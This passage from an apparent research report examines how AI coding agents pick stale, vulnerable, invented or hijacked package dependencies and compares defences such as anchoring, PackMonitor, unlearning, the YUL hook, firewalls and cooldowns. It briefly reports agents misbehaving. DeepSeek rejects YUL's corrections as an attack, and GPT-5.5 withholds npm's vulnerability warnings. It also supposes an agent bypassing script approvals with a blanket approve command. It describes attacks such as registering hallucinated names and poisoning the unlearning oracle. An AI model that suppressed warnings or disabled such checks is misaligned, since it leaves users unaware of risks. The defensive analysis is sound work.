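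An instruction such as "add Python packages with `uv add`" might work better, because a model can follow it without remembering which versions have flaws. PinTrace could not test this because its models had no tools.

### Supplying a checked version

For version anchoring, Wang and colleagues chose each package's most recent release with no known CVE, or the release with the fewest known CVEs if every release had some. Anchoring cut the share of exposed tasks from 36.7–55.7% to 10.9–27.6%, so models usually follow a version number given in the prompt. Adding documentation made little further difference to security, unsurprisingly, since a list of functions contains no information about flaws.

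Some exposure remained because about 9% of the packages had no clean release. But 10–22% of the package versions in the anchored answers were vulnerable, more than the supplied list would explain. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that the models also added packages that were not on the list and pinned some of them to vulnerable versions.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the 9% counts each package once, while the other figure counts every mention. One popular package without a clean release could account for many mentions. Django, which 88 of the 1,000 questions use, may be such a package, given the mismatched dates. GPT-5.4 also had only 109 exposed tasks left.

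Still, the models probably did add packages. The accepted Stack Overflow answers import 1.6 packages on average, while the models' unaided answers mentioned 2.3 to 3.5. When an agent starts a new project, nobody knows in advance which packages it will use either, so a harness would have to look up each package as the model chooses it.

The list also goes out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues built theirs from February 2026 data, so any release of the requests library it could have offered lacks the security fix that came out on 25 March. Their rule has no waiting period, so it could select a hijacked release in the hours before anyone reports it. A model may also reject a correct version that it doesn't recognise, as DeepSeek sometimes did in the KTH study.

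### Better compatibility

Anchoring improved compatibility even more than security. On BigCodeBench, the share of programs that installed and passed the type checker ranged from 16% to 77% without help and from 79% to 92% with anchoring. The share that passed the benchmark's tests rose from 6–49% to 32–52%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate on these tests rose from 7% to 46%, mainly because its packages now installed.

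GPT-5.4, whose packages usually installed anyway, passed slightly fewer tests with anchoring (46.7%, down from 48.6%).

The baseline and anchored conditions don't seem to cover the same tasks. The baseline used 724 tasks, but the anchored percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks only for a set of 630. If the missing 94 tasks had been included and had all failed, compatibility with anchoring would be about 79% for both models, barely above GPT-5.4's baseline of 77% but still far above Claude's baseline of 16%.

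For some models, leaving out the version number works about as well as anchoring. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely gave a version in the manifest format, where PinTrace supplied the newest release, and the model's code passed 49% of the tests. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a version for about half of its packages in that format, and its code passed 31%, compared with 41% when anchored. Anchoring therefore helps most with models that often give a version number.

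Adding documentation improved test results for four models and worsened them for six. Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Their search used the text of the user's question, which describes a goal rather than the functions the code will need. The retrieved functions may also conflict with what the model learned in training about another version of the library.

### Retrieval and invented names

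Retrieval means searching a database for entries relevant to a request and adding them to the prompt. Researchers, including Spracklen and colleagues (2024), have tried to prevent invented package names by searching a copy of the package registry. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that retrieval lowered the invented share of DeepSeek-Coder's package names from 16.1% to 12.2%. Asking CodeLlama to check and correct its own answers lowered its share only from 26.3% to 25.5%.

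In August 2026, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues) reported a larger test, comparing seven defences on eight open models. The models have one to eight billion parameters, making them much smaller than the models behind leading coding agents. Each model answered 1,000 requests per programming language with a list of useful packages. For retrieval, the researchers used the five best matches from the registry.

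| Language | Invented names, no defence | Invented names, retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, retrieval reduced invented names in 18 of 32 combinations of model and language, but the detailed results show a reduction in 24. Seven of the eight exceptions are in JavaScript, where only one model improved. Djire and colleagues suspect the npm search index or its settings but did not find the cause, so it is unclear whether better retrieval would fix the problem.

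Most of the other defences change how a model picks each piece of text, without consulting a registry. The simplest, always picking the most likely piece, lowered the average rate from 29.7% to 25.6%, the same result as asking the model to review its own answer. A more elaborate method called DoLa, which compares the predictions of different layers of the model, raised the average to 38.0%.

Retrieval gave much less protection in another test, where the user told the model to install and use a package that did not exist. Without a defence, 47–93% of the package names in the answers were invented. Retrieval or self-review gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations, but in Ruby the rate with retrieval was still 64–87%. An agent faces a similar situation when a skill file tells it to run a package such as react-codeshift.

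Such studies can overstate their "before" rates if they count modules that come with Python, such as `os` and `math`, as invented packages. Djire and colleagues found that this mistake can inflate a rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov checked for it in the 2026 results for leading models and found no instances.

### Restricting a model to names on a list

PackMonitor prevents a model from finishing a package name that isn't on an approved list. It works while the model is writing:

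1. Before use, the program converts a list of 706,618 PyPI names into a map of permitted letters. For any partial name, the map shows which letters can come next.
2. As the model writes its answer, the program watches for `pip install` in a block of code. It leaves all other text alone.
3. After `pip install`, the model assigns a score to every possible next piece of text, as usual. The program then gives a probability of zero to each piece that could not continue any name on the list.
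4. The model can end the name only when the letters so far form a complete name on the list. If it starts another name in the same command, the process repeats.

Suppose a model is about to recommend `google-protobuf` for Google's Protocol Buffers format. PyPI has no package of that name (the right one is `protobuf`), so the program blocks it. But if the model has already written `google-`, it can finish only with one of the many real names that start that way, such as `google-cloud-storage`, which would install without an error but do a different job.

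In tests with five open models, the rate of invented names fell to zero, and each answer took 0.06 to 0.58 seconds longer. The models' scores on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, did not change. This is weak evidence about side effects, because its tasks are to write short functions, and the answers would rarely contain an install command.

PackMonitor guarantees only that every name after `pip install` in a chat answer is on the list, provided that the list is correct. Liu and colleagues did not test manifests, container files or agents at work, and an agent that writes package names into `requirements.txt` would bypass PackMonitor. Using it requires control over how the model generates text, so customers of closed models would need the company that runs the model to adopt it.

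A name on the list can still belong to the wrong package. PyPI has a package called `tabula`, so PackMonitor would allow it for the PDF task described earlier. It would also allow a malicious package that nobody has reported yet, and it does not block old versions. Version numbers also form a finite list, so the same technique could in principle block invented or known-vulnerable ones, but someone would have to update the list whenever a new flaw became public.

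### Retraining on newer data

Retraining can teach a model about packages, functions and flaws that were missing from its predecessor's training data, but the new data usually still includes the old manifests.

Wang and colleagues propose a more targeted approach, in which a company would search its training data for package versions that appear often and have a published flaw, then give the passages that mention them less weight or attach a warning. They did not test it. When they reported their findings, OpenAI support replied that "right now there's no built-in CVE check when suggesting versions". Support staff may not know what the company's researchers are working on, so the reply is weak evidence about OpenAI's plans.

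Even a perfect version of this method could cover only flaws that were public when the training data ended. A model trained on data up to January 2026 could learn to avoid requests 2.31.0 in favour of 2.32.4, but two months later a flaw was published in 2.32.4 as well.

Companies can update a model more cheaply by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In their 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on answers without invented names. The rate of invented names fell sharply, but so did the models' ability to write code:

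| Model | Invented names before | Invented names after | HumanEval before | HumanEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 16.1% | 2.7% | 72.6% | 45.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.3% | 10.3% | 18.3% | 4.3% |

### Editing and unlearning

Model editing tries to avoid that damage by changing only a small part of the model. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; a different team from PackMonitor's) introduces a method called BOUND. It uses requests that lead a model to name both real and invented packages to identify the parts of the model that most affect its preference between them. It then adds a small set of new parameters to those parts and trains only the new parameters. The training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, and penalises changes to the model's other answers.

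BOUND reduced the rate of invented names by 79.9% on the requests used for editing and by 65.4% on new requests for package recommendations. When the models wrote code, the reduction was only 12.8%. Writing code is closer to what an agent does, so the 12.8% figure is more relevant here.

Unlearning, a related approach, trains a model to stop producing certain outputs. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) applies it repeatedly to invented package names. The model answers a programming request, and a program checks the package names in the answer against PyPI. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text roughly unchanged. Once a request no longer produces invented names, the model rewords it and the process starts again.

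In one example, a DeepSeek model first recommended two nonexistent packages, `wsgi` and `asgi`, for building a web framework. After training, it almost always chose `uvicorn` and `wsgiref`. The check establishes only that a name exists, so both passed, even though `wsgiref` comes with Python and doesn't need to be installed.

| Model | Invented names before | Invented names after | Average coding score before | Average coding score after |
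|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 21.2% | 2.6% | 67.0 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 27.8% | 6.1% | 77.4 | 73.2 |

The smaller model lost no coding ability overall, a much better result than fine-tuning had in 2024. The larger one lost about four points. A simpler method that only makes invented names less likely reduced their share to 7.2% and 13.8%, with almost no change in coding scores. The more complex method's advantage therefore comes with a loss of coding ability on the larger model.

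The test was also fairly easy. The researchers trained the models on 20 requests chosen because they produced many invented names, then tested them on 40 rewordings of the same requests. The results therefore show that the effect survives rewording, but not how the models would do on unrelated programming tasks.

Neither BOUND nor adaptive unlearning addresses old versions, for which corrections can become outdated sooner than they do for invented package names. A name that does not exist today will probably not exist next month. In Churilov's data, people registered only about 1% of invented names within six months. But a correction about the newest version of a package can be outdated by the next release, so a company would have to keep editing the model for every package that developers commonly use.

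### When the registry gives the wrong signal

Adaptive unlearning uses the registry to decide which package names to strengthen. If an attacker registers `wsgi` before training starts, the check finds that the package exists, and training makes the model recommend it more often. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning and warn that nothing in the process would reveal it.

Churilov's 1% suggests that this would affect few names, but an attacker needs only one that a model produces often.

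Spracklen and colleagues recommend training with a saved copy of the package registry, audited for names that attackers have registered. An older copy gives attackers less opportunity because it excludes recent registrations. But it also excludes legitimate new packages, so the training would teach the model to avoid them.

Retrieval and PackMonitor have the same weakness, since both accept whatever the registry contains, but their mistakes are easier to undo than those a model learns in training. Once the registry removes a malicious package, PackMonitor will block it as soon as its list is updated, whereas a model that has learned to recommend the name needs more training.

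## Which checks outside the model stop a bad dependency?

No single check stops every kind of bad dependency. A hook corrects nearly all stale versions by looking up each one before the agent writes it, while cooldowns and blocking install scripts do more against hijacked releases. If the agent invents a package name that an attacker registered long ago, the package can pass all three checks. A list of approved packages or a check of the publisher is more likely to stop it.

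A dependency passes five points on its way from the model's output to a finished project:

| Point | Example of a check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the file write | YUL, the KTH hook | Old versions, names that don't exist | Hijacked new releases |
| Install command | Socket Firewall, Aikido Safe Chain | Known malware | Old releases with ordinary flaws |
| Registry or company proxy | Cooldown | Releases that are too new | Malware that has been public for a long time |
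| Pull request | Search of a vulnerability database | Published flaws | Damage done during installation |
| After the merge | Dependabot, Renovate | Flaws published later | Everything that ran before the update |

### How YUL works

Sharma and colleagues designed YUL to catch an old version as soon as the model produces it. In their example, an agent writes a `requirements.txt` that lists `numpy==1.26.4`, `pandas<3` and a made-up package, `numpyfast`.

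1. The agent tries to save the file, and the harness passes the proposed text to YUL before anything reaches the disk.
2. YUL parses the text and extracts each package name and version.
3. YUL queries PyPI for the newest stable release of each package.
4. YUL blocks the write, because numpy 2.5.4 is out, the pandas range excludes the newest release (3.0.6), and PyPI has no package called numpyfast.
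5. The agent receives an error message with the corrections: numpy 2.5.4, the range `>=3.0.6,<4.0.0` for pandas, and a request to replace numpyfast with a real package.
6. The agent writes the file again, and YUL repeats the check until every entry passes.

YUL also checks install commands that name a version, such as `npm install react@19.3.1`. It lets `npm install react` through, because npm normally fetches the newest release. An earlier version of the hook, which KTH described in July 2026, checked only exact pins, so it let through ranges like `pandas>=2.2,<3`.

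With the YUL hook on, Opus ended on the newest release in 39 of 42 stale runs (93%) and DeepSeek in 52 of 54 (96%). The runs without the hook were a separate set that happened to include the same number of stale runs for each model. These results slightly understate what YUL did, because the study counts only the package each task is about. In one DeepSeek run, YUL corrected four GitHub Actions entries, but the study counts only one.

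### Five failures and a guarantee

According to the paper, YUL "guarantees that no stale dependency is ever written, downloaded and executed". But five of the 96 stale runs did not end on the newest release:

- In two DeepSeek runs, both with GitHub Actions, the model took the correction for an attack and never accepted it.
- In two Opus runs, the agent put an old version in a part of a Rust manifest that applies only to one type of Windows build, which YUL doesn't parse. (In one of them, a safeguard had flagged the task as a cybersecurity request, so Claude Code had switched to Opus 4.8.)
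- In one Opus run, the agent deliberately kept an old Java package for compatibility.

The parsing failures are the easiest to fix, because a Rust manifest has a fixed set of places for dependencies. A Python `setup.py` file is harder because it is a program. One DeepSeek run built its list of dependencies with Python code that YUL could not parse, and no parser could handle every way of doing that.

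The other three failures are puzzling, since YUL checks every retry and should have kept the old version off the disk. Sharma and colleagues don't explain how it got there. Perhaps the agent wrote the file with an ordinary shell command, which YUL may not recognise as a change to a manifest.

Some of the successes may have been mistakes, because the study checks whether a run ended on the newest release but not whether the project still met its requirements. With the hook, DeepSeek ended on the newest release in all 22 of its stale Java runs. Some of those runs were probably for the Kotlin project that had to run on Java 7, in which case YUL would have replaced a version that the agent had chosen for a good reason.

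The results are good, but the guarantee is too strong. It covers only the manifests and commands that YUL can read, and an installer may still pick an old release from a range that YUL accepts. The July version also let a write through whenever the registry lookup failed. This is sensible because the tool would otherwise stop all work during an outage, but it means that version could not offer a guarantee.

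YUL is much stronger against package names that don't exist. To imitate an attacker's instruction, the researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent Java package without looking it up. Claude Code complied, and YUL blocked the change.

### At the install command

A hook at the install command can check a package's source and its known vulnerabilities, neither of which YUL checks. Bagmar and Saraf wrote one for Claude Code that intercepts `pip install` and applies seven checks before it runs. The hook looks for misspelled, nonexistent and very new packages, and for versions with known vulnerabilities in OSV. It also looks for download addresses other than the official registry in the command, requirements files and pip's settings.

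The hook caught 10 of the 11 attacks it was designed for. In the one it missed, an error message in the project's own code recommended installing `data-utils`, a real but unrelated package. Every model in the study refused that suggestion on its own, but none refused the vulnerable pinned versions that the hook blocked. The hook and the models missed different attacks, which is a reason to use both.

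The hook's name and source checks wrongly flagged five of the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages. That rate excludes the vulnerability check, which would stop work far more often in existing projects with old dependencies. Sharma and colleagues add that the hook accepts outdated versions with no known flaw, and that it can't check GitHub Actions, which have no install command.

It matters whether a check blocks the installation or only prints a warning. Bagmar and Saraf told Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to install 20 vulnerable package versions from each of three registries. The installers for Python and Rust print no warning, and neither model mentioned any of the flaws in those packages. npm prints a warning after it installs the package. Opus passed this warning on to the user in all 20 cases, but GPT-5.5 in only one.

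An explicit instruction can help an agent refuse a vulnerable dependency. When told to check every pinned version against known CVEs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a vulnerable version of the package urllib3 in 10 of 10 runs, up from two of 10. Similar warnings had almost no effect in PinTrace, where the models had no tools. The urllib3 test covered only one model and one package, and instructions to check names and sources had no effect on vulnerable versions.

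### Firewalls for packages

Several companies offer free programs that sit between the package manager and the registry and block malware:

- **Socket Firewall Free** blocks malware that a person has confirmed, including in transitive dependencies. According to Socket, it only warns about packages that its AI scanner has flagged, and it lets packages through if nobody has scanned them. It can't block a package that is already stored on the machine. The user has to put `sfw` in front of each command, so an agent that runs plain `npm install` may bypass it.
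- **Aikido Safe Chain** also blocks malware, and Aikido says that it falls back to the last clean version. It originally held back releases less than 24 hours old, and Aikido has since raised the limit to 48 hours.
- **Supply-Chain Firewall**, from Datadog, blocks known malware and asks the user whether to continue if a package has an ordinary vulnerability. If an agent answers that question itself, the check may achieve little. The tool's page on PyPI lists npm, pip and Poetry as supported, but not uv, which the agents in the KTH study used for Python.

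Replit, which runs an online coding agent, switches on a firewall from Socket by default, so its users don't have to remember a prefix.

These descriptions come from the companies themselves. An independent study, *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 malware detection tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. The share of malicious packages caught ranged from 44% to 99% across the tools, and the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 50% to almost 100%. The best combination of tools classified 97.2% of the packages correctly.

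Even that would be awkward in practice, because almost every package a project installs is harmless. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 2.8% of harmless packages. The typical GitHub project in the pinning study by He and colleagues had 161 npm dependencies, so it would get four or five false alarms. This explains why Socket waits for human review before it blocks anything in the free version, but an attacker can use the time that review takes.

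Detectors also become outdated. Guo and colleagues found that the performance of one machine-learning tool fell from 87% to 39% between 2021 and 2023. Attackers' code had become shorter and simpler rather than more sophisticated, so it looked more like ordinary packages.

### Install scripts and sandboxes

Many hijacked releases attack through an install script, a program that comes with a package and runs during installation. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) describes a typical case, released on 11 July 2026. Installing the package was enough to start a program that collected cloud passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the settings of AI coding tools.

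npm used to run such scripts automatically. Since version 12, which came out in July 2026, it runs them only for packages that the project has approved, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The same version refuses dependencies from arbitrary web addresses by default, the feature that the PhantomRaven campaign exploited. pnpm, another JavaScript package manager, had disabled install scripts in January 2025, as blog.stephane-robert.info notes.

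A study by the data company Databricks suggests that install scripts are a good target for checks. It covers about 5,400 malicious npm packages from December 2025 to October 2026 (summarised in EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*). Hijacked packages made up only 7% of the total but more than 99% of the downloads at risk. In 78% of the hijacked versions, the attacker had added or changed an install script.

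In the other 22%, the attacker had not. Malware can also run when a program first uses the package, as in the npm campaign of August 2026 that OpenSourceMalware investigated. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) reports another such package, which had millions of downloads. Blocking install scripts gains little time against this kind of malware when an agent installs the package, since agents usually test their code within minutes.

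The approved list also needs protection from the agent. npm silently skips the scripts of packages that are not on the list, so a package that needs its script may fail later for no obvious reason. An agent trying to fix the failure could run `npm install-scripts approve --all`, which approves every package. A harness can prevent this by requiring the user's permission for that command.

A sandbox limits the damage from malware that gets past every other check. It restricts which files, passwords and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. The University of Cambridge advises its developers to run applications in containers with few credentials, because a developer's own machine usually holds many more. Such a container would have held little for the jscrambler malware to steal. But a sandbox doesn't show whether a dependency is safe, and once someone merges the agent's work, the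 same package may run on a server that holds real passwords.

### At the registry or a company proxy

A company can route every download through its own proxy, which applies one rule to all developers and agents. This is more reliable than a setting on each machine. For example, AWS notes that older versions of pip silently ignore the cooldown setting. The proxy works only if the network blocks agents from downloading directly from the public registry.

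*Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) is a rare first-hand account of such a proxy. The proxy holds back npm and PyPI releases for seven days, and it refused 71 downloads in its first 12 days. The ones Jurković examined were ordinary releases of popular packages. The rule's inconvenience is therefore about six refusals a day, while its benefit depends on how often hijacks occur. For files with no upload date, AWS recommends treating their age as unverified and leaves each company to decide what its proxy should do with them.

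Public registries run their own checks, with mixed results. In September 2026, four npm releases contained the code of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads from one package to another. Woollacott reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (2026) that the releases got past npm's malware scanning even though researchers had already documented the code.

Another check uses provenance, a signed record of where and how a release was built. pnpm can refuse a release that has weaker proof of origin than the package's earlier releases. This stops an attacker who has stolen only a password, but not one who controls the maintainers' automated build system. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a hijacked release with valid provenance, and Databricks found that the most popular packages hit by an August 2026 attack were compromised through their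 build systems.

An approved-package list is the strictest rule a proxy can apply. If the list contains only reviewed packages, an agent can't install a package whose name it invented, even after an attacker has registered that name. However, someone has to review each new package, and the agent's work stops until they do. A list of names alone also allows old versions and hijacked releases of approved packages, so the proxy still needs a rule for versions.

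A less demanding option is to look for packages with suspicious details. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) describes a tool that considers a package's age, author, description and number of releases as well as whether its name exists. On 1,734 pieces of model-written code, checking these details produced 10 extra flags, all for the same two packages.

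Hillah and colleagues do not claim that either package is malicious, and their tool gives each flag a probability of only about 30%. They report that the extra flags are statistically significant, but the ten flags cover only two packages, so they are not ten independent results. The method is useful for choosing which packages a person should review, but its results are too uncertain to justify blocking a package.

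### In the pull request

A pull request is normally the last chance for a person to look at a change before it is merged. Singla and colleagues recommend searching a vulnerability database then. In their data, the search would have flagged all 924 vulnerable versions that agents chose, because they counted only flaws that were already public. That is about one alert for every 41 dependencies that an agent added or updated, few enough for a reviewer to read.

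It's unclear from the 924 how much such a search would miss. The search can't find unpublished flaws, and databases may lack private packages or list the wrong versions. It also doesn't show whether an attacker could reach the flaw in that particular program.

By this stage, the agent has already installed the package and run its code, so the search comes too late to stop malware.

A lockfile makes the search more complete because it includes transitive dependencies, which Singla and colleagues did not check. It also keeps out a malicious release that an attacker publishes the day after the merge.

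### After the merge

Update bots handle flaws that become public after the review. In a 2017 study by Mirhosseini and Parnin, cited by Sharma and colleagues, projects with bots that proposed updates upgraded 1.6 times as often as projects without them. Teams that install a bot may already care more about updates, so the bots may not account for the whole difference.

Newer findings on update bots are less encouraging. In Datadog's figures, the median dependency fell further behind between 2025 and 2026, although bots had been available for years. Singla and colleagues cite research finding that Dependabot's limited knowledge of compatibility hindered safe updates. Someone also has to merge a proposed update before it takes effect.

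Dependency-update bots now delay new releases. Dependabot waits three days by default, and *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that Renovate's recommended settings now do the same for npm releases.

Agents have started to do some of the same work as update bots. In Singla and colleagues' data, version updates made up 25.5% of agents' dependency changes and 15.8% of people's. But an agent that updates a package from memory can replace one old version with another, whereas a bot reads the current version from the registry. Bots are therefore still useful in projects where agents write most of the code. They are especially useful for GitHub Actions, because YUL's corrections pin each action to one exact state, which doesn't change unless something updates it.

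### The newest release or a week-old one

YUL and a cooldown conflict just after a new release. YUL rejects a pin on any older release, while a package manager with a seven-day cooldown won't install the new one. An agent that has to satisfy both can't pin any version until the cooldown ends.

An open version range solves this problem in most package managers. YUL accepts `pandas>=2` because the range allows the newest release, and the installer can then choose the newest release that is old enough. The conflict remains for GitHub Actions, which don't have these ranges.

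Always taking the newest release can also lead an agent to install malware. During the few hours in March 2026 when npm listed a hijacked version of axios as the newest, YUL would have blocked a pin on the previous, clean version and suggested the hijacked one.

Waiting is risky when the new release fixes a published flaw, because attackers can read the advisory too. AWS therefore pairs its one-day cooldown with instructions for bypassing it when someone needs a security fix. A rule for agents can likewise require a cooldown but allow an exception for security fixes.

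### One combined rule, tried on three cases

The following rule is an illustration that nobody has tested on agents:

1. Discard every release with a published flaw or a malware report.
2. From the rest, take the newest release that has been public for at least seven days.
3. Take a newer release only if an advisory names it as the fix for a flaw in the newest release that has passed the seven days.

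| Case | What the rule does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An agent writes `requests==2.31.0` from memory | Discards it because of its three published flaws and chooses a newer release | Safe version |
| An attacker publishes a hijacked release of jscrambler | Rejects it as too new and chooses an earlier release | Attack blocked |
| An agent invents a name that an attacker registered two years ago | Finds an old release with no reports against it | Malware installed |

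On 2 October 2026, the rule would have chosen the newest release of `requests`, 2.34.2, because it had been out for more than two months. On 27 March, the rule would have chosen version 2.33.0 even though it was only two days old, because the advisory published with it listed it as the fix for a flaw in the 2.32 series. A plain seven-day cooldown would have kept the project on a version with a known flaw until 1 April.

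The jscrambler case shows why the waiting period matters. News of the attack was out by 13 July, two days after the hijacked release. A one-day wait might not have been enough, but the rule would have blocked that version for several more days after the news, giving a database time to record the attack.

The exception for security fixes is the weakest part of the rule against hijacks. It has to rely on an independent advisory, since an attacker can write "fixes a security flaw" in the release notes. It should also allow only the exact release that the advisory names. Otherwise an attacker could publish a malicious release just after a real fix, and the rule would accept both. An attacker who could also publish a convincing advisory could still get a malicious release accepted.

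The invented name gets through because the rule only chooses between releases of a package and doesn't check whether the package is the right one. For example, it would accept `tabula` for the PDF task described earlier. Malware can also stay public for a long time. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes a campaign that has published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) adds that advisories did not cover all of them, so a search of the advisory databases would have missed some.

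To stop a bad package with a two-year history and thousands of downloads, the agent would have to check who publishes it, or the company would have to allow only packages whose publisher someone has already checked. A longer cooldown would not help, and neither would a newer model that invents the same name. A manual check like the one at Softjourn might not help either, because the package's history and download count don't look suspicious.
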